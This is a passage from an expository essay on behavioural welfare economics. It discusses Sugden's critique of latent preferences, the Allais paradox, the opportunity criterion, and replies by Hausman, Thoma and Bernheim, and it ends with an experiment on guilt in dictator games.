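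The snack experiment shows how hard it would be to find the missing explanation. On Sugden's account, a hungry person attends more to the energy and taste of a chocolate bar, and less to how refreshing and healthy an apple is. To recover his latent preference, an economist would have to know how much attention each attribute deserves. Giving every attribute equal attention would not solve the problem, because the result depends on how one counts attributes. The effect of a snack on weight could count as one attribute or as two, health and slimness. Defining the right balance as the one that yields his true preference would be circular, since true preferences are supposed to be the product of right reasoning.

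A purifier might reply that someone who will eat the snack next Tuesday afternoon should consider how hungry he will be then, and ignore how hungry he is now. That seems right, and it would remove one distortion, but it would not determine how much weight he should give to his health relative to his enjoyment.

### Savage changes his mind

The French economist Maurice Allais once asked Leonard Savage to imagine two choices between gambles. Savage, who gave expected utility theory its best-known set of axioms, noticed that his own answers violated them.

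| | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Gamble 3 | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| Gamble 4 | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as many people do. No one who maximises expected utility can have both preferences. Let the utility of nothing be 0, the utility of $2,500,000 be 1, and the utility of $500,000 be *v*. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that

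*v* > 0.10 + 0.89*v*, or 0.11*v* > 0.10.

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 implies the opposite, that 0.10 > 0.11*v*. The theory allows a person to prefer Gambles 1 and 3, or Gambles 2 and 4, but does not favour either pair.

Savage resolved the conflict by picturing all four gambles as prizes on the same hundred lottery tickets.

| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
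| 1 | $500,000 | nothing | $500,000 | nothing |
| 2 to 11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing | nothing |

In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 give the same prize whichever gamble he takes, so he decided to ignore them. On the remaining eleven tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. Both choices then depend on whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He found that he would not, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and wrote that he had corrected an error.

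Infante and colleagues point out that Savage introduced a third choice, between a sure $500,000 and a gamble on eleven tickets, and consulted his inclination there. At first this only gave him one more preference to reconcile with the others. He then let it decide the matter, apparently because he felt surer of it. He was entitled to do so, but no axiom required him to trust that inclination over his original liking for Gamble 4, which he admitted he still felt. Someone equally committed to the axioms might have kept Gamble 4 and given up Gamble 1, so Savage's reversal doesn't show that he had discovered his true preference, though it would be natural to describe it that way.

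Savage's story shows that a person who accepts expected utility theory can settle on preferences that satisfy it. An economist can learn little from it about what an ordinary person with the same pattern of choices really prefers, especially if that person has never accepted the theory. Savage defended the axiom that requires a complete ranking only on practical grounds. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, notes that Savage recognised that people sometimes waver between options without being indifferent.

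### Choosing as if one had made a mistake

Bleichrodt and his co-authors would correct the Allais choices as they correct other choices about risk. Suppose that, in the terms of prospect theory, a woman gives a 99 per cent chance a decision weight of 0.91, an 11 per cent chance 0.20 and a 10 per cent chance 0.19. Moving from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 lowers her chance of winning at least $500,000 from 100 to 99 per cent, which reduces its decision weight by 0.09. Moving from Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 lowers that chance from 11 to 10 per cent, which reduces its weight by only 0.01. Both moves give her the same 10 per cent chance of the larger prize. She can therefore prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. The correction replaces her weights with the true probabilities, and one of these preferences disappears.

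Infante and colleagues ask where she went wrong. She would have made an error if she had tried to calculate expected utilities and mistaken her decision weights for probabilities. But the experimenter told her that there was a 1 per cent chance of winning nothing, and she would surely say so if asked. The correction shows only that she chose *as if* she had been maximising expected utility with false beliefs. Expected utility theory predicts many choices fairly well because people like bigger prizes and better odds, and any sensible way of deciding will reflect that, so the theory's success is no evidence that people reason by it and occasionally make mistakes.

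The same objection applies to the correction for losses. Sugden imagines that you win a competition and may take either €100 or a 50% chance of €250. You could think of both prizes as gains, or you could think that you are already €100 better off and that the gamble risks this sum for a chance of €150 more. The gamble looks more attractive the first way. Sugden compares the two views to the drawing that can be seen as a vase or as two faces, and he thinks it makes no sense to ask which view is correct.

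Infante and colleagues would allow the calculation, because someone may have to make a decision using inconsistent answers. They accept a more modest practice they call *regularisation*, which means adjusting data to fit a model without claiming that the adjusted figures were true all along. For instance, an economist who models unemployment by region may need to give every job seeker one home address. Some people have two homes and some have none, so the economist adopts a more or less arbitrary rule, which nobody would take as showing where these people really live.

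Sugden breaks regularisation of preferences into three choices, all of which the planner makes:

- a theory that describes how people choose, such as prospect theory;
- a theory of the consistency that the planner's own judgements should have, such as expected utility theory;
- a rule for turning preferences of the first kind into preferences of the second, such as replacing decision weights with probabilities.

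Planners need consistency more than the people they serve do. A private citizen may say that she takes one choice at a time and doesn't care whether her choices fit together, but officials who divide a health budget between treatments answer to the people who pay for it, and those people can reasonably expect a consistent justification. Sugden thinks the proposal by Bleichrodt and his co-authors is best read as a response to this need for consistency in planning, since they denied that the inconsistencies showed any irrationality in the patient and blamed the survey methods instead.

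Regularisation changes what the planner may claim, but not the calculation. In the earlier example of the unconscious patient, the doctor can still use the corrected utility of 0.42 and operate when the chance of a cure is 45 per cent, but can no longer say that the patient would really have wanted the operation.

### How far Bernheim and Rangel are purifiers

Infante and colleagues think that Bernheim and Rangel come close to purification when they delete suspect choices, which is a weaker charge than the one they bring against Sunstein and Thaler. Sugden clarifies it in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*. P* itself involves no inner rational agent. But when an analyst discards a choice because the person misunderstood her options, and says she would have done better to choose something else, the analyst is reconstructing the reasoning she should have followed and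 the preference it would have revealed.

Sugden accepts this in some cases. When Norma takes the yellow box because she misremembers what is in it, he agrees it is reasonable to say she would be better off with the red one. But he objects to Bernheim's study of financial education with Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi. The researchers described the same investment to people in two ways and asked what it was worth to them now. For example, they might describe $100 invested for twelve years either as paying out about $201 or as earning 6 per cent a year, compounded. Many people don't understand compound interest, and may give the two descriptions different values. If a test confirmed that a person misunderstood it, the researchers treated the value that person gave to the stated payout as the correct one.

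Sugden replies that a payout and a rate of return are like two languages for describing the same flow of cash, and neither is more correct than the other. An analyst could isolate and correct a false belief about the cash flow only if Norma decided by working out the cash flow and then discounting it, which Sugden finds implausible for someone with no training in finance. He sees it as a kind of elitism to infer from people's ignorance of financial mathematics that they make mistakes in everyday decisions.

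This criticism goes too far. If Norma adds $6 a year for twelve years and expects to receive $172, she is wrong about how much money she will get, whatever language one prefers. Bernheim also suggests a way to test whether the two descriptions are equally useful to her. She may be willing to pay to learn the payout when she knows only the rate, but not to learn the rate when she already knows the payout. Sugden's point is stronger for someone who makes no calculation and simply feels differently about "6 per cent" and "$201". A poor score on a test of compound interest would not show that a false belief about the payout had influenced such a person.

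### Judging arrangements by opportunity

Sugden's own proposal does not rely on latent preferences. He first set it out in *The opportunity criterion* (2004), and in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* he says he began with a hunch that economists could still defend markets if coherent preferences turned out not to exist. He starts from the principle that having more options is in a person's interest, whether or not she chooses among them consistently. A planner who lets someone choose between a mug and $5 gives her more opportunity than one who hands her either of them, and does not need to ask whether she values the mug as a seller or as a chooser. If the planner has to give her one of the two without asking her, the principle does not determine which, because neither option includes the other.

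In an economy, one person's options also depend on what other people do. A shopper can buy the last loaf only if nobody else takes it. Sugden (2016), in *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity*, therefore applies the idea to everyone's options together. An arrangement gives each person a set of possible changes to what she owns, from which she picks one. It meets the *opportunity criterion* under two conditions:

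- The changes that people pick fit together, so that whatever one person gains, others give up.
- Every other combination of changes that would fit together is either already open to them or includes a *dominated* change for someone. A change is dominated if the person could already have the same goods and more money.

Suppose Ann owns a mug and $20, and Ben owns only $20. If the law forbids them to trade, the arrangement fails, because Ann could otherwise sell Ben the mug for $5, both might want this, and neither already has an option that gives them the same goods and more money than this trade would.

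Now suppose both can trade mugs at $5. They cannot trade at $6 or $4, but Ben would have no reason to pay $6 when he can have the mug for $5, and Ann would have no reason to accept $4 when she can get $5. The arrangement meets the criterion if both want to trade at $5 or neither does. If only one does, the price has to change.

An economist can apply this test without knowing what the mug is worth to Ann. She may refuse $5 for it only because she already owns it, but the test depends on whether she could have sold it. The only assumption about what people want is that they prefer more money to less, all else being equal.

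The criterion does not determine who should own what. If the government makes Ann pay Ben $3 and then lets them trade at $5, the arrangement still passes, because any way of undoing the payment would leave Ben with less money than he could otherwise have. Sugden also defines a *strong opportunity criterion*, which applies the same test to every group within the economy, including single individuals. The $3 payment fails this test because Ann can no longer keep exactly what she started with. The strong criterion therefore protects whatever people own at the outset. Anyone who thinks the starting distribution is unjust would have to change it first, and Sugden's results do not establish whether to do so.

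He proves that any market in which everyone can trade at the same prices, and in which supply equals demand, meets the strong criterion. When any group of people exchange goods and money among themselves, their net gains, valued at market prices, add up to zero, because everything stays within the group. If each person's net gain is zero, the market already offers everyone those terms or better. Otherwise someone has a net loss, and the market offers that person the same goods with more money left over. Either way, the market has not deprived the group of any exchange that all its members might have wanted.

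The converse is true only of large economies. With two people, an arrangement could let Ann sell mugs to Ben at $6 or buy them from him at $4, and still pass. But if there are two people in Ben's position and each owns some mugs, they might want to trade with each other at $5, which the arrangement does not allow. As an economy grows by adding copies of its members, the arrangements that still pass come ever closer to a single set of prices.

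These theorems resemble the classic results that competitive markets are efficient, but they don't require anyone to have consistent preferences. Bernheim and Rangel reached a similar result by a different route, finding that markets remain efficient by the standard of P*. Both results concern trading what people already have, and neither shows that people will choose well.

### Advice to citizens

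Sugden addresses citizens, who may agree among themselves on rules that benefit each of them, whereas most welfare economists write as if they were advising a benevolent planner. His approach is known as *contractarianism*. Collins quotes Sugden's reply to people who ask what he would do about the diets of the very obese: "I am not a benevolent autocrat, nor the adviser to one". If he saw an obese stranger order a huge breakfast in a restaurant, he would consider it none of his business. He also notes that when Thaler and Sunstein write that "we" should try harder to help "them" save for retirement, nearly all their readers are among the people to be helped.

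The change of audience explains why Sugden can set welfare aside. He compares himself to a financial adviser whose 30-year-old client is choosing a pension. The client doesn't know whether at 75 she will want to travel, pay for care, help her children or leave money to a home for stray dogs. The adviser can tell her that a larger pension is better than a smaller one without judging which of these uses would be best. In the same way, citizens can want more opportunity before they know what they will prefer. They may want officials to respect their choices even when they know those choices will depend on the setting.

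The comparison works well for money, which people can put to almost any use, and less well for options they may later regret having. It also assumes that the pension costs the client nothing extra. Citizens who choose rules for a whole economy often have to give up some opportunities to gain others, and the adviser's simple advice does not settle which to give up.

### Bernheim's objections

Bernheim has questioned whether Sugden's alternative avoids the difficulties of behavioural welfare economics. According to Sugden, Bernheim objects that economists could equally well advise citizens about welfare, that the opportunity criterion may settle too few questions to be useful, and that an arrangement can only pass or fail the criterion.

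Sugden agrees that economists can advise citizens about methods of judging policy. But if a method corrects people's errors, he thinks those people must first accept that they make them. Most consumers would admit that they don't read the small print when they renew their insurance, so they could reasonably support a regulator who makes insurers display the most important terms. Sunstein defends fuel-economy rules for new cars because he thinks buyers neglect running costs even when a label shows them. Sugden replies that a contractarian can support such rules for this reason only if buyers agree that they neglect those costs. This condition is hard to meet, because someone who ignores fuel costs may not notice that she does. Economists could show her the evidence and ask again, though her answer might then depend on how they presented it.

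The complaint that Sugden's criterion settles too little is harder to assess. P* does not rank options when a person's choices between them conflict. Sugden answers that his criterion cannot fail for that reason, since it uses actual choices only to determine whether supply equals demand. That is a fair answer to the objection as he understands it, but the criterion leaves other comparisons unsettled, such as a mug against $5, or one market economy against another in which different people are rich.

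Sugden concedes that his original criterion allows only a pass or a fail, and sketches an extension. For each group of people, he considers all the exchanges among them that are either open to them or dominated for one of them. Opportunity increases if these sets grow. For example, suppose a bag of coffee costs $4 on one island and $8 on another, and the two islands cannot trade with each other. If trade opens and the price settles at $6 on both, opportunity increases by this measure, because people on different islands can now make exchanges that were closed to them before.

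Yet coffee drinkers on the cheaper island can now afford less than before, and Sugden accepts that some people's options may shrink in this way. He argues that everyone can have a wide range of opportunities only if each person's range may grow or shrink as others use theirs, and he acknowledges that markets cannot be fair. A citizen who expects to gain from many such changes over a lifetime might accept this. The argument is weaker for someone who has just lost her livelihood, but Sugden's approach requires an argument that she too could accept.

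Malte Dold and Mario Rizzo raise a further objection in *Taking psychology seriously*. They regard the opportunity criterion as an improvement but think it neglects people's need to feel competent and in control of their lives. Sugden answers that people can pursue this for themselves, for instance by taking a more interesting job at lower pay. He admits two gaps in his account. Giving some people new options may change the tastes of others who never chose those options, as when a hypermarket alters the culture of a small town. Some people also want protection from options they expect to find irresistible.

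Sugden has tended to play down problems of self-control. If a woman resolves at New Year to drink less and later orders an extra glass of wine in a restaurant, he is inclined to say that she has changed her mind. The New Year encourages resolutions just as the restaurant encourages drinking, and in the restaurant she may well think that a good life has room for spontaneity. This is persuasive if she orders the wine happily, but not if she wishes, as she orders, that she could stop herself. Sugden now concedes that his scepticism about how often this happens was perhaps too casual. Such a person might ask the restaurant not to serve her, and a shorter wine list would be better for her.

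## Replies to the inner rational agent argument

A woman who orders another drink while wishing she could stop seems to have a preference that her choice does not express. Defenders of purification say we can recognise such a preference without imagining a consistent reasoner inside her.

### Hausman's reply and the rejoinder

In *On the Econ within* (2016), Hausman identifies three criticisms in the case against purification. ("Econ" is Thaler and Sunstein's name for the perfectly rational person of economics textbooks.) The methodological criticism is that psychology gives no basis for attributing purified preferences to anyone. The epistemological criticism is that economists have little evidence of what those preferences are. The normative criticism is that policies should make it easier for people to choose rather than satisfy preferences they never reveal.

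Hausman answers the methodological criticism with another version of Joe, who generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman infers from these concerns and regrets that health and appearance matter more to Joe than the pleasure of sweets, and that his latent preference is for fruit. Joe can confirm or dispute this account. Hausman thus denies that a latent preference must come from an inner agent that weighs everything up.

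He responds to the epistemological criticism that economists can sometimes discover what people would prefer if they had no false beliefs and reasoned without error, for instance through experiments that present the options without bias. He responds to the normative criticism that a planner can value people's opportunities to choose and still care how well they choose, though the two aims may conflict. He also objects that the Allais gambles are a misleading example, because some theories of rational choice defend Savage's original answers. That may be so, but it hardly helps purifiers, who would then have to decide which theory to use to identify mistakes.

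Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply in *'On the Econ within'* that latent preferences need not exist, and that an economist can assume they do without ever mentioning an inner agent. They say they are not making the epistemological criticism that these preferences are hard to find, or the normative criticism that satisfying them would fail to respect people's autonomy.

They also doubt that an experiment can present options without bias. An experimenter can try to find out which of two options someone prefers by letting her choose between them, or by asking what sum of money she would find exactly as good as each. Neither method is obviously biased, but for some pairs people tend to choose one option and put the higher price on the other, apparently because choosing and pricing involve different mental operations. Hausman himself wrote about this pattern, known as preference reversal,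 in 1992.

Infante and colleagues fill in Joe's story differently. Their Joe cares about his health and appearance, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that one can be too bound by one's resolutions. When he looks at his waistline in the mirror and isn't hungry, he deeply regrets the cake. But if he had reached the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat the cheaper fruit. Asking him what matters most won't settle the question, because his answer may depend on where he is when asked. One advocate of behavioural welfare economics privately suggested asking Joe which setting best represents his true self, but his idea of his true self may also change with the setting.

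This rejoinder changes the example and openly drops the word "binges". If a man regrets eating sweets whenever he isn't looking at them, and never regrets going without, it seems stubborn to deny that he would rather eat fewer. But that preference may not settle today's choice. Someone can care far more about health than about cake and still reasonably eat a slice, because one slice does little harm. Hausman would need to know how much cake Joe considers too much, which Joe's general concerns don't reveal.

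### Hausman changes his mind

In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022), Hausman accepts that Thaler and Sunstein's position commits them to an inner rational agent. He describes Mary, a borderline diabetic who eats two helpings of chocolate mousse at a dinner party and wishes the next morning that she had more self-control. She knew the risks when she ate it, so no false belief explains her choice. Her preference the next morning may reflect who she really is, but she may equally be a food lover who has not shaken off an ascetic upbringing. If people form many of their preferences only when they have to choose, an economist who claims to purify Mary's preferences is inventing a ranking.

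Hausman contrasts Mary with Gertrude in *Hamlet*, who drinks wine without knowing that it is poisoned. She wanted wine and did not want to poison herself, so her own preferences show that she made a mistake. Hausman would purify preferences only when they rest on false beliefs like hers, and would otherwise rely on prudential rules of thumb. For example, fruit is healthier than mousse, better health is good for people, and mousse has no other benefit of general importance. These rules may be wrong about Mary, so he thinks they justify putting the fruit at the front, where anyone can ignore it, but are a questionable basis for coercion.

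Hausman credits Sugden with the objection that such rules are not based on any account of well-being. He answers that a cafeteria owner does not need a theory of well-being to know that health is usually good for people. That seems right for cafeterias. It is also better than the answer Sugden says he has heard from Sunstein and many others, that people's errors are too obvious and too important to need a definition, because Hausman states what standard he is using. But he has given up the claim that the standard is the person's own judgement, and his rules do not help a planner choose between a mug and $5.

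### Coherence without an inner reasoner

Hausman's earlier reply left open what a latent preference could be, if not the product of some inner process. One possible answer uses the distinction between *procedural* and *structural* rationality. A person is procedurally rational if she forms her attitudes in the right way, for instance by sound reasoning. She is structurally rational if her beliefs, intentions and preferences are coherent, however she formed them.

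The philosopher John Broome has done much of the work on what structural rationality requires. For example, if someone intends an end and believes that it requires a certain action that is up to her, she must intend the action. She might meet this requirement by luck, or because a friend pointed out a mismatch between her beliefs and intentions.

The two kinds of rationality can conflict. Suppose a billionaire will pay you to believe that *p* is true, that *p* implies *q*, and that *q* is false, and you could use the money to save humanity. Good deliberation might favour having those beliefs even though they contradict one another.

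The inner rational agent is a capacity for reasoning, so it belongs with procedural rationality. A purifier can instead define a person's purified preferences as those the person would have if she were structurally rational and her attitudes otherwise changed as little as possible. On this definition, consistent preferences need not come from any special way of reasoning. The economist uses coherence as a standard for assessing preferences, regardless of how they were formed.

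Suppose that Hausman's Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit instead of cake, and knows that the choice is his, but still intends to choose the cake. If we replace that last intention with an intention to choose the fruit, his attitudes become coherent, so on this account he has a purified preference for fruit.

The definition also provides a reply to one objection in the rejoinder. Infante and colleagues argue that "error" plays no part in the best psychological explanations of context-dependent choice. If a display draws Joe's attention to the cake's taste, they argue, that is enough to explain why he takes it, and calling the choice a mistake adds nothing to the explanation. But a standard for judging behaviour need not explain it. A pupil's answer that 7 × 8 = 54 is wrong even if a psychologist can explain it without calling it wrong.

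Two difficulties remain. The first is to explain why preferences that Joe does not have should be evidence about his welfare. A purifier can reply that preferences are only evidence of what is good for people, as Hausman holds, and that they are good evidence when they are self-interested, well informed and free of rational flaws. If a coherent Joe's preference for fruit is good evidence of what benefits him, it is presumably also good evidence of what benefits the actual Joe, who differs only in being less coherent. The actual Joe might swap the fruit for a chocolate bar, and even pay extra to do so. That may be a reason not to hand out fruit, but it does not show that eating it would be bad for him.

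The other difficulty is that several equally small changes may make a person's preferences coherent. Joe would be just as coherent if he kept his plan to eat cake and gave up his intention to stay healthy. A purifier can choose between them using outside evidence, such as the general truth that health is good for people. Joe's preferences would still matter, because a coherent preference for cake would be stronger evidence about him than any general truth.

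This tie-breaker works for Joe because hardly anyone disputes the value of health, but it does not work for the mug. Our imaginary student would be coherent if she valued the mug at either $3.12 or $7.12 in both roles, and no general truth about human welfare favours either price. Savage, too, could have restored consistency by changing either of his answers. And if coherence does not require people to rank every pair of options, someone who simply takes whatever is at the front of the counter may have no conflicting attitudes. Infante and colleagues do not discuss structural rationality, but their point that sound reasoning may fail to produce a unique ranking also applies to coherence.

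### Thoma's different foundation

Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, agrees with Sugden that economists should not attribute complete latent preferences to people who choose inconsistently, but denies that economists must therefore stop measuring how well options serve people's interests. She starts from the premise that economists should defer to people's own views of their interests, either because those views determine what is good for them or out of respect for their autonomy.

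Economists usually represent welfare by a ranking of options. Many also assume that the ranking describes an actual attitude, the person's all-things-considered preference, and that her interests consist in satisfying it. Thoma allows that a ranking could record welfare, but rejects the assumption that it describes such an attitude, because that assumption leads to a dilemma. If latent preferences are actual states of mind, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against her own better judgement, which is not a plausible account of people who make the Allais choices. If they are hypothetical, they may have little to do with what she cares about now. For example, a woman might lose all desire to read if she already knew everything, but that would not help us judge whether reading is in her interest today.

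Thoma therefore bases welfare on desires about the features of options. A cafeteria customer, for example, wants food that is healthy, tasty and cheap. He typically has no stored ranking of the snacks, and forms one when he has to choose, by weighing how far each snack has the features he wants. His desires set his ends, and the ranking is a judgement about the best means to them. It can be mistaken by his own standards if he reasons badly or gets his facts wrong. One snack is better for him than another if it better fulfils his desires on balance.

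On this foundation, requiring a complete ranking is often too demanding. One snack may be healthy and tasty but expensive, another tasty and cheap but unhealthy, and a third cheap and healthy but bland. The customer's desires may be too vague, and too different in kind, to determine one correct trade-off between these features. Thoma adds that even if rationality required him to settle on one arbitrarily, the resulting ranking would be more precise than his actual interests.

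P* does not require that precision. Unless there is clear evidence of a misunderstanding, Thoma treats each of the customer's conflicting choices as a permissible way of weighing his desires. If he picks chocolate in one setting and a banana in another, there may be no fact about which serves him better, or there may be one that nobody has the evidence to establish. In either case the analyst is right to leave them unranked. If he never takes liquorice, wherever it is on the counter, this suggests that the other snacks serve his desires better. Context-independent choices count because they suggest that his desires determine which option is better, and the analyst does not have to regard them as more rational than his other choices.

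That inference depends on how varied the settings are. A customer might never take liquorice in any setting an economist has studied, yet take it in an equally reasonable setting that nobody has tried. Even so, Thoma's account gives P* a justification that doesn't require an inner rational agent. She concludes that Sugden's critique gives economists no sufficient reason to rank only sets of opportunities, especially as his criterion also leaves many comparisons unresolved.

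Sugden replies that she has said where the reasoning starts but not how it proceeds. Her proposal might work if people's desires were consistent with one another, but he sees no psychological basis for assuming that they are. Momentary cues may affect what matters to a person as much as they affect which snack they choose, and their choice may change because what matters to them has changed.

This reply seems only to add to the cases that P* leaves unranked. Suppose a customer cares more about taste when he is hungry and more about health when he has eaten. The analyst can include both settings, and P* will rank one snack above another only if his choices in the two settings agree. The reply is a bigger problem for correcting mistakes, which requires his ends to stay the same once he understands his options. If telling him how much sugar is in a drink also makes him think about his weight,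 his new choice may reflect new priorities as well as better information.

Thoma's account allows planners to overrule people about means while deferring to them about ends, but she has doubts about this. If respect requires us to defer to people who are wrong about what is good for them, it is unclear why we may overrule them when they are wrong about how to get it. The doubt is less serious for economists who defer to people only because people know their own ends best, since someone can know their own ends without knowing facts about their options, such as what is inside a closed box.

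### Bernheim's defence without true preferences

In his 2021 defence, Bernheim separates three grounds for distrusting choices: people may misjudge what would benefit them (judgement critiques), their judgements may not form a single ranking (coherence critiques), and they may not act on their judgements (implementation critiques). He and Taubinsky had earlier grouped coherence and implementation together, but he came to think this obscured an important difference.

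The difference matters because a person cannot fail to act on a ranking that she does not have. Economists who explain every inconsistency as a failure of implementation must therefore assume that she has a true preference and departed from it. Bernheim, who thinks that talk of weakness of will usually hides a disagreement about her aims, does not need this assumption. In his two steps, he answers judgement critiques by setting choices aside and coherence critiques by leaving options unranked.

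He also gives an example of correcting a mistake without appealing to a true preference. A woman does not foresee how impatient she will be later. In one setting, she makes a choice today expecting to make the later decisions herself. In the other, she knows that a machine will make those decisions for her, and she has studied its rule. The machine decides exactly as she would, so the consequences of today's choice are the same in both settings, but she misjudges them only in the first. An economist can discard her choice in the first setting and keep her choice in the second without deciding whether her later impatience is an error.

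Sugden is pleased that Bernheim and Thoma both accept his argument against most other versions of behavioural welfare economics. His remaining objection is to the way Bernheim sets choices aside, not to P*. He thinks setting choices aside in this way reconstructs a latent preference even where the correction is reasonable, as it is for Norma and her boxes.

This disagreement is partly about words. Norma would take the red box if she could see inside both. Sugden describes this as a latent preference, and Bernheim describes it as a choice in another setting. The difference would matter if, with both boxes open, she took the apples on some days and the pears on others. A purifier who believed in an inner rational agent would then have to work out which she really preferred. Bernheim could discard the choice she made while expecting bananas and leave apples and pears unranked.

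Sugden's objection has more force in the example of the machine. Nobody faces that choice, so the economist has to infer what the woman would choose from a model of how she would decide if she foresaw her own behaviour. The inference can be no better than the model, and Sugden is right to ask whether real people reason anything like that.

### How much depends on incompleteness

The argument against the inner rational agent succeeds against economists who treat inconsistency alone as proof of error and then claim to have found the person's complete ranking. It shows that a cafeteria director cannot tell whether Joe really prefers cake or fruit merely from the fact that his choice depends on the display. It also refutes the claim that Bleichrodt and his co-authors' corrected utilities are what a patient wanted all along. The argument does not refute corrections based on separate evidence of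 a false belief, or partial rankings such as P*. It also does not apply to Hausman's rules of thumb, because he does not claim that they are the person's own standard.

The main objection to complete latent rankings is that sound reasoning may leave some options unranked. If psychologists fully described sound reasoning and found that it ranked every pair of options the same way in every setting, latent preferences would exist, and the remaining objections would be about how to discover them and whether to act on them. If they found instead that it left cake and fruit unranked, the director would have no preference between the two to find, however good the psychology. The lack of such a description matters mainly because, without it, purifiers cannot show which of these is true.

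A planner may have no single ranking to follow even when a person's ranking has no gaps. Joe may rank cake and fruit without hesitation both at the mirror and in the cafeteria, and reason soundly each time from what he cares about then, but his rankings differ because his ends have changed. Philosophical argument cannot determine how often people are in this position, or how often they have merely made a mistake they would correct if someone pointed it out.

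## What belongs to the option and what to its setting

Joe's choices in the cafeteria conflict only if the cake he takes from the front of the counter and the cake he leaves at the back are the same option. Each method requires someone to decide whether they are. Bernheim and Rangel must decide this before they can say that a person never takes *y* when *x* is available. A purifier must say which differences between outcomes a consistent preference may depend on. Sugden must decide too, because whether an exchange is dominated depends on which goods count as the same. If Ben thinks a mug bought from Ann differs from one bought from a stranger, a stranger who charges less is not offering him the same good for less.

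### The delegation test

An analyst could remove every inconsistency between choices by counting each detail of the setting as part of the option. Each option would then be available only once, so no two choices could conflict, but a choice would also provide no evidence about any other decision.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if a planner made the decision instead of the person. A feature can belong to the option if it concerns only the experience of having that option, since this would stay the same. Features of the act of choosing would change, because someone else would be choosing, so they belong to the ancillary condition. For example, a planner who has to give a woman a red car or a green one can sensibly ask which she would pick, because the colour doesn't depend on who chooses.

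The time of choosing fails this test. Suppose someone picks fruit when choosing a week ahead and chocolate when choosing on the spot. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that the options are simply fruit and chocolate, and that her choices between them conflict. Her choices would be consistent if the time of choosing were part of each option, so that "fruit she chooses a week ahead" and "fruit she chooses on the spot" were different options. But a planner can only give her fruit or chocolate that *he* chooses, and she has never faced those options. We could leave out who chooses and speak only of "chocolate chosen on the spot". The planner would then copy her, picking fruit if he decided a week ahead and chocolate if he decided at the last minute. Bernheim and Rangel reject this because deciding on the spot does not mean the same for him as it does for her.

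The test is less decisive for the mug. If a planner takes a mug from a student who has just received it and hands her $5, she may feel the loss as keenly as if she had sold it. If so, giving up a mug and never having one are different experiences, and $7.12 and $3.12 are the values of two different things. But if she feels the loss only when she has to agree to the sale, her role as seller belongs to the setting, and the two figures are conflicting values for the same thing. The experiment fits either account. Bernheim and Rangel point out that their method at least shows where analysts disagree when they draw the line differently, but a planner with one mug to allocate still has to decide where to draw it.

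The test also uses the planner's descriptions of the options. On a view associated with the economist Michael Bacharach, people choose between options as they describe them. Joe may see "the cake at the front" as a different option from "the cake at the back". He is then consistent when he chooses the cake at the front over the fruit at the back, and the fruit at the front over the cake at the back.

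The position probably makes no difference to Joe once he is eating, though he might enjoy having what the cafeteria seems to recommend. The larger problem is that his description doesn't help the director, who wants to know whether the cake at the front is better for him than the fruit at the front. He has never chosen between those, because only one of them can be at the front. She could ask him to choose between two cafeterias, one with each arrangement, but he would reach one of them first, and that order could affect his choice too.

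### When choosing is part of what matters

Having someone else choose also changes how people feel about the outcome. Erna, the polite dinner guest, refuses the last apple but could eat it happily if her host put it on her plate, so her refusal is a poor guide to what the host should do.

Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, revised in 2025, call this the Non-Comparability Problem. Suppose a person's welfare depends on the menu *A* as well as on the option *x* she takes from it, so that we write it as *U*(*A*, *x*). Her choice of *x* shows only that

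*U*(*A*, *x*) ≥ *U*(*A*, *y*) for every other option *y* on *A*.

If we add any amount *W*(*A*) to both sides, the inequality still holds, so we can't tell from her choices whether she is better off facing one menu or another. Suppose sharing a prize equally is worth 5 to her, and keeping it is worth only 3 because she would feel guilty. If a planner gives her the whole prize, the menu has one item and she makes no choice. The prize might be worth 8 to her in that case, or only 1.

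Economists have tried to get round this by letting people pay to avoid a decision. If someone would take $2 rather than face a decision that would earn her $3, economists infer that deciding costs her $1. But avoiding a decision can cause guilt too, as we saw with the man who splits a prize equally. Bernheim and colleagues prove that economists cannot separate the value of an outcome from the feelings about choosing it, even with a record of choices, choices between menus, choices between sets of menus and so on. If we raise the value of keeping the prize by 3, and also raise the guilt of choosing to keep it by 3 at whatever stage that choice is made, every choice in the record stays the same. Economists who assume that the feelings disappear at the last stage they observe cannot test that assumption with the same record.

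Their solution is to ask people how each option would make them feel, use choices to find out how much each feeling matters, and then apply those weights to outcomes that somebody else imposes. In August and September 2021 they tried this online with 2,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They dropped 60, mostly for inattention or technical faults, and base the main results on the 2,365 who answered the standard version of the questions. Each participant had a randomly assigned partner and faced two or three kinds of task:

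- In seven *dictator games*, the participant chose between a more equal and a less equal allocation. The first offered $2 for the participant and $0.50 for the partner, or $4 and nothing. In later games the partner's share of the more equal allocation rose to $2, and then the participant's share of the less equal one fell to $2.50. The partner would learn what the participant had chosen and rejected.
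- In eight *computer choices*, a computer imposed one of the same allocations, and the partner would learn that the participant was not responsible. Most participants did not know what else the computer could have picked.
- In four *opt-out games*, which about half the participants played, the participant could enter a dictator game or take between $3 and $5 to avoid it. If the participant opted out, the partner would never hear of the game.

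The researchers picked one outcome at random to pay out. After each decision, participants rated their guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, sense of fairness, sense of unfairness, happiness and overall satisfaction from 1 to 5, allowing for how they expected to feel later. In the games they also rated the options they had turned down.

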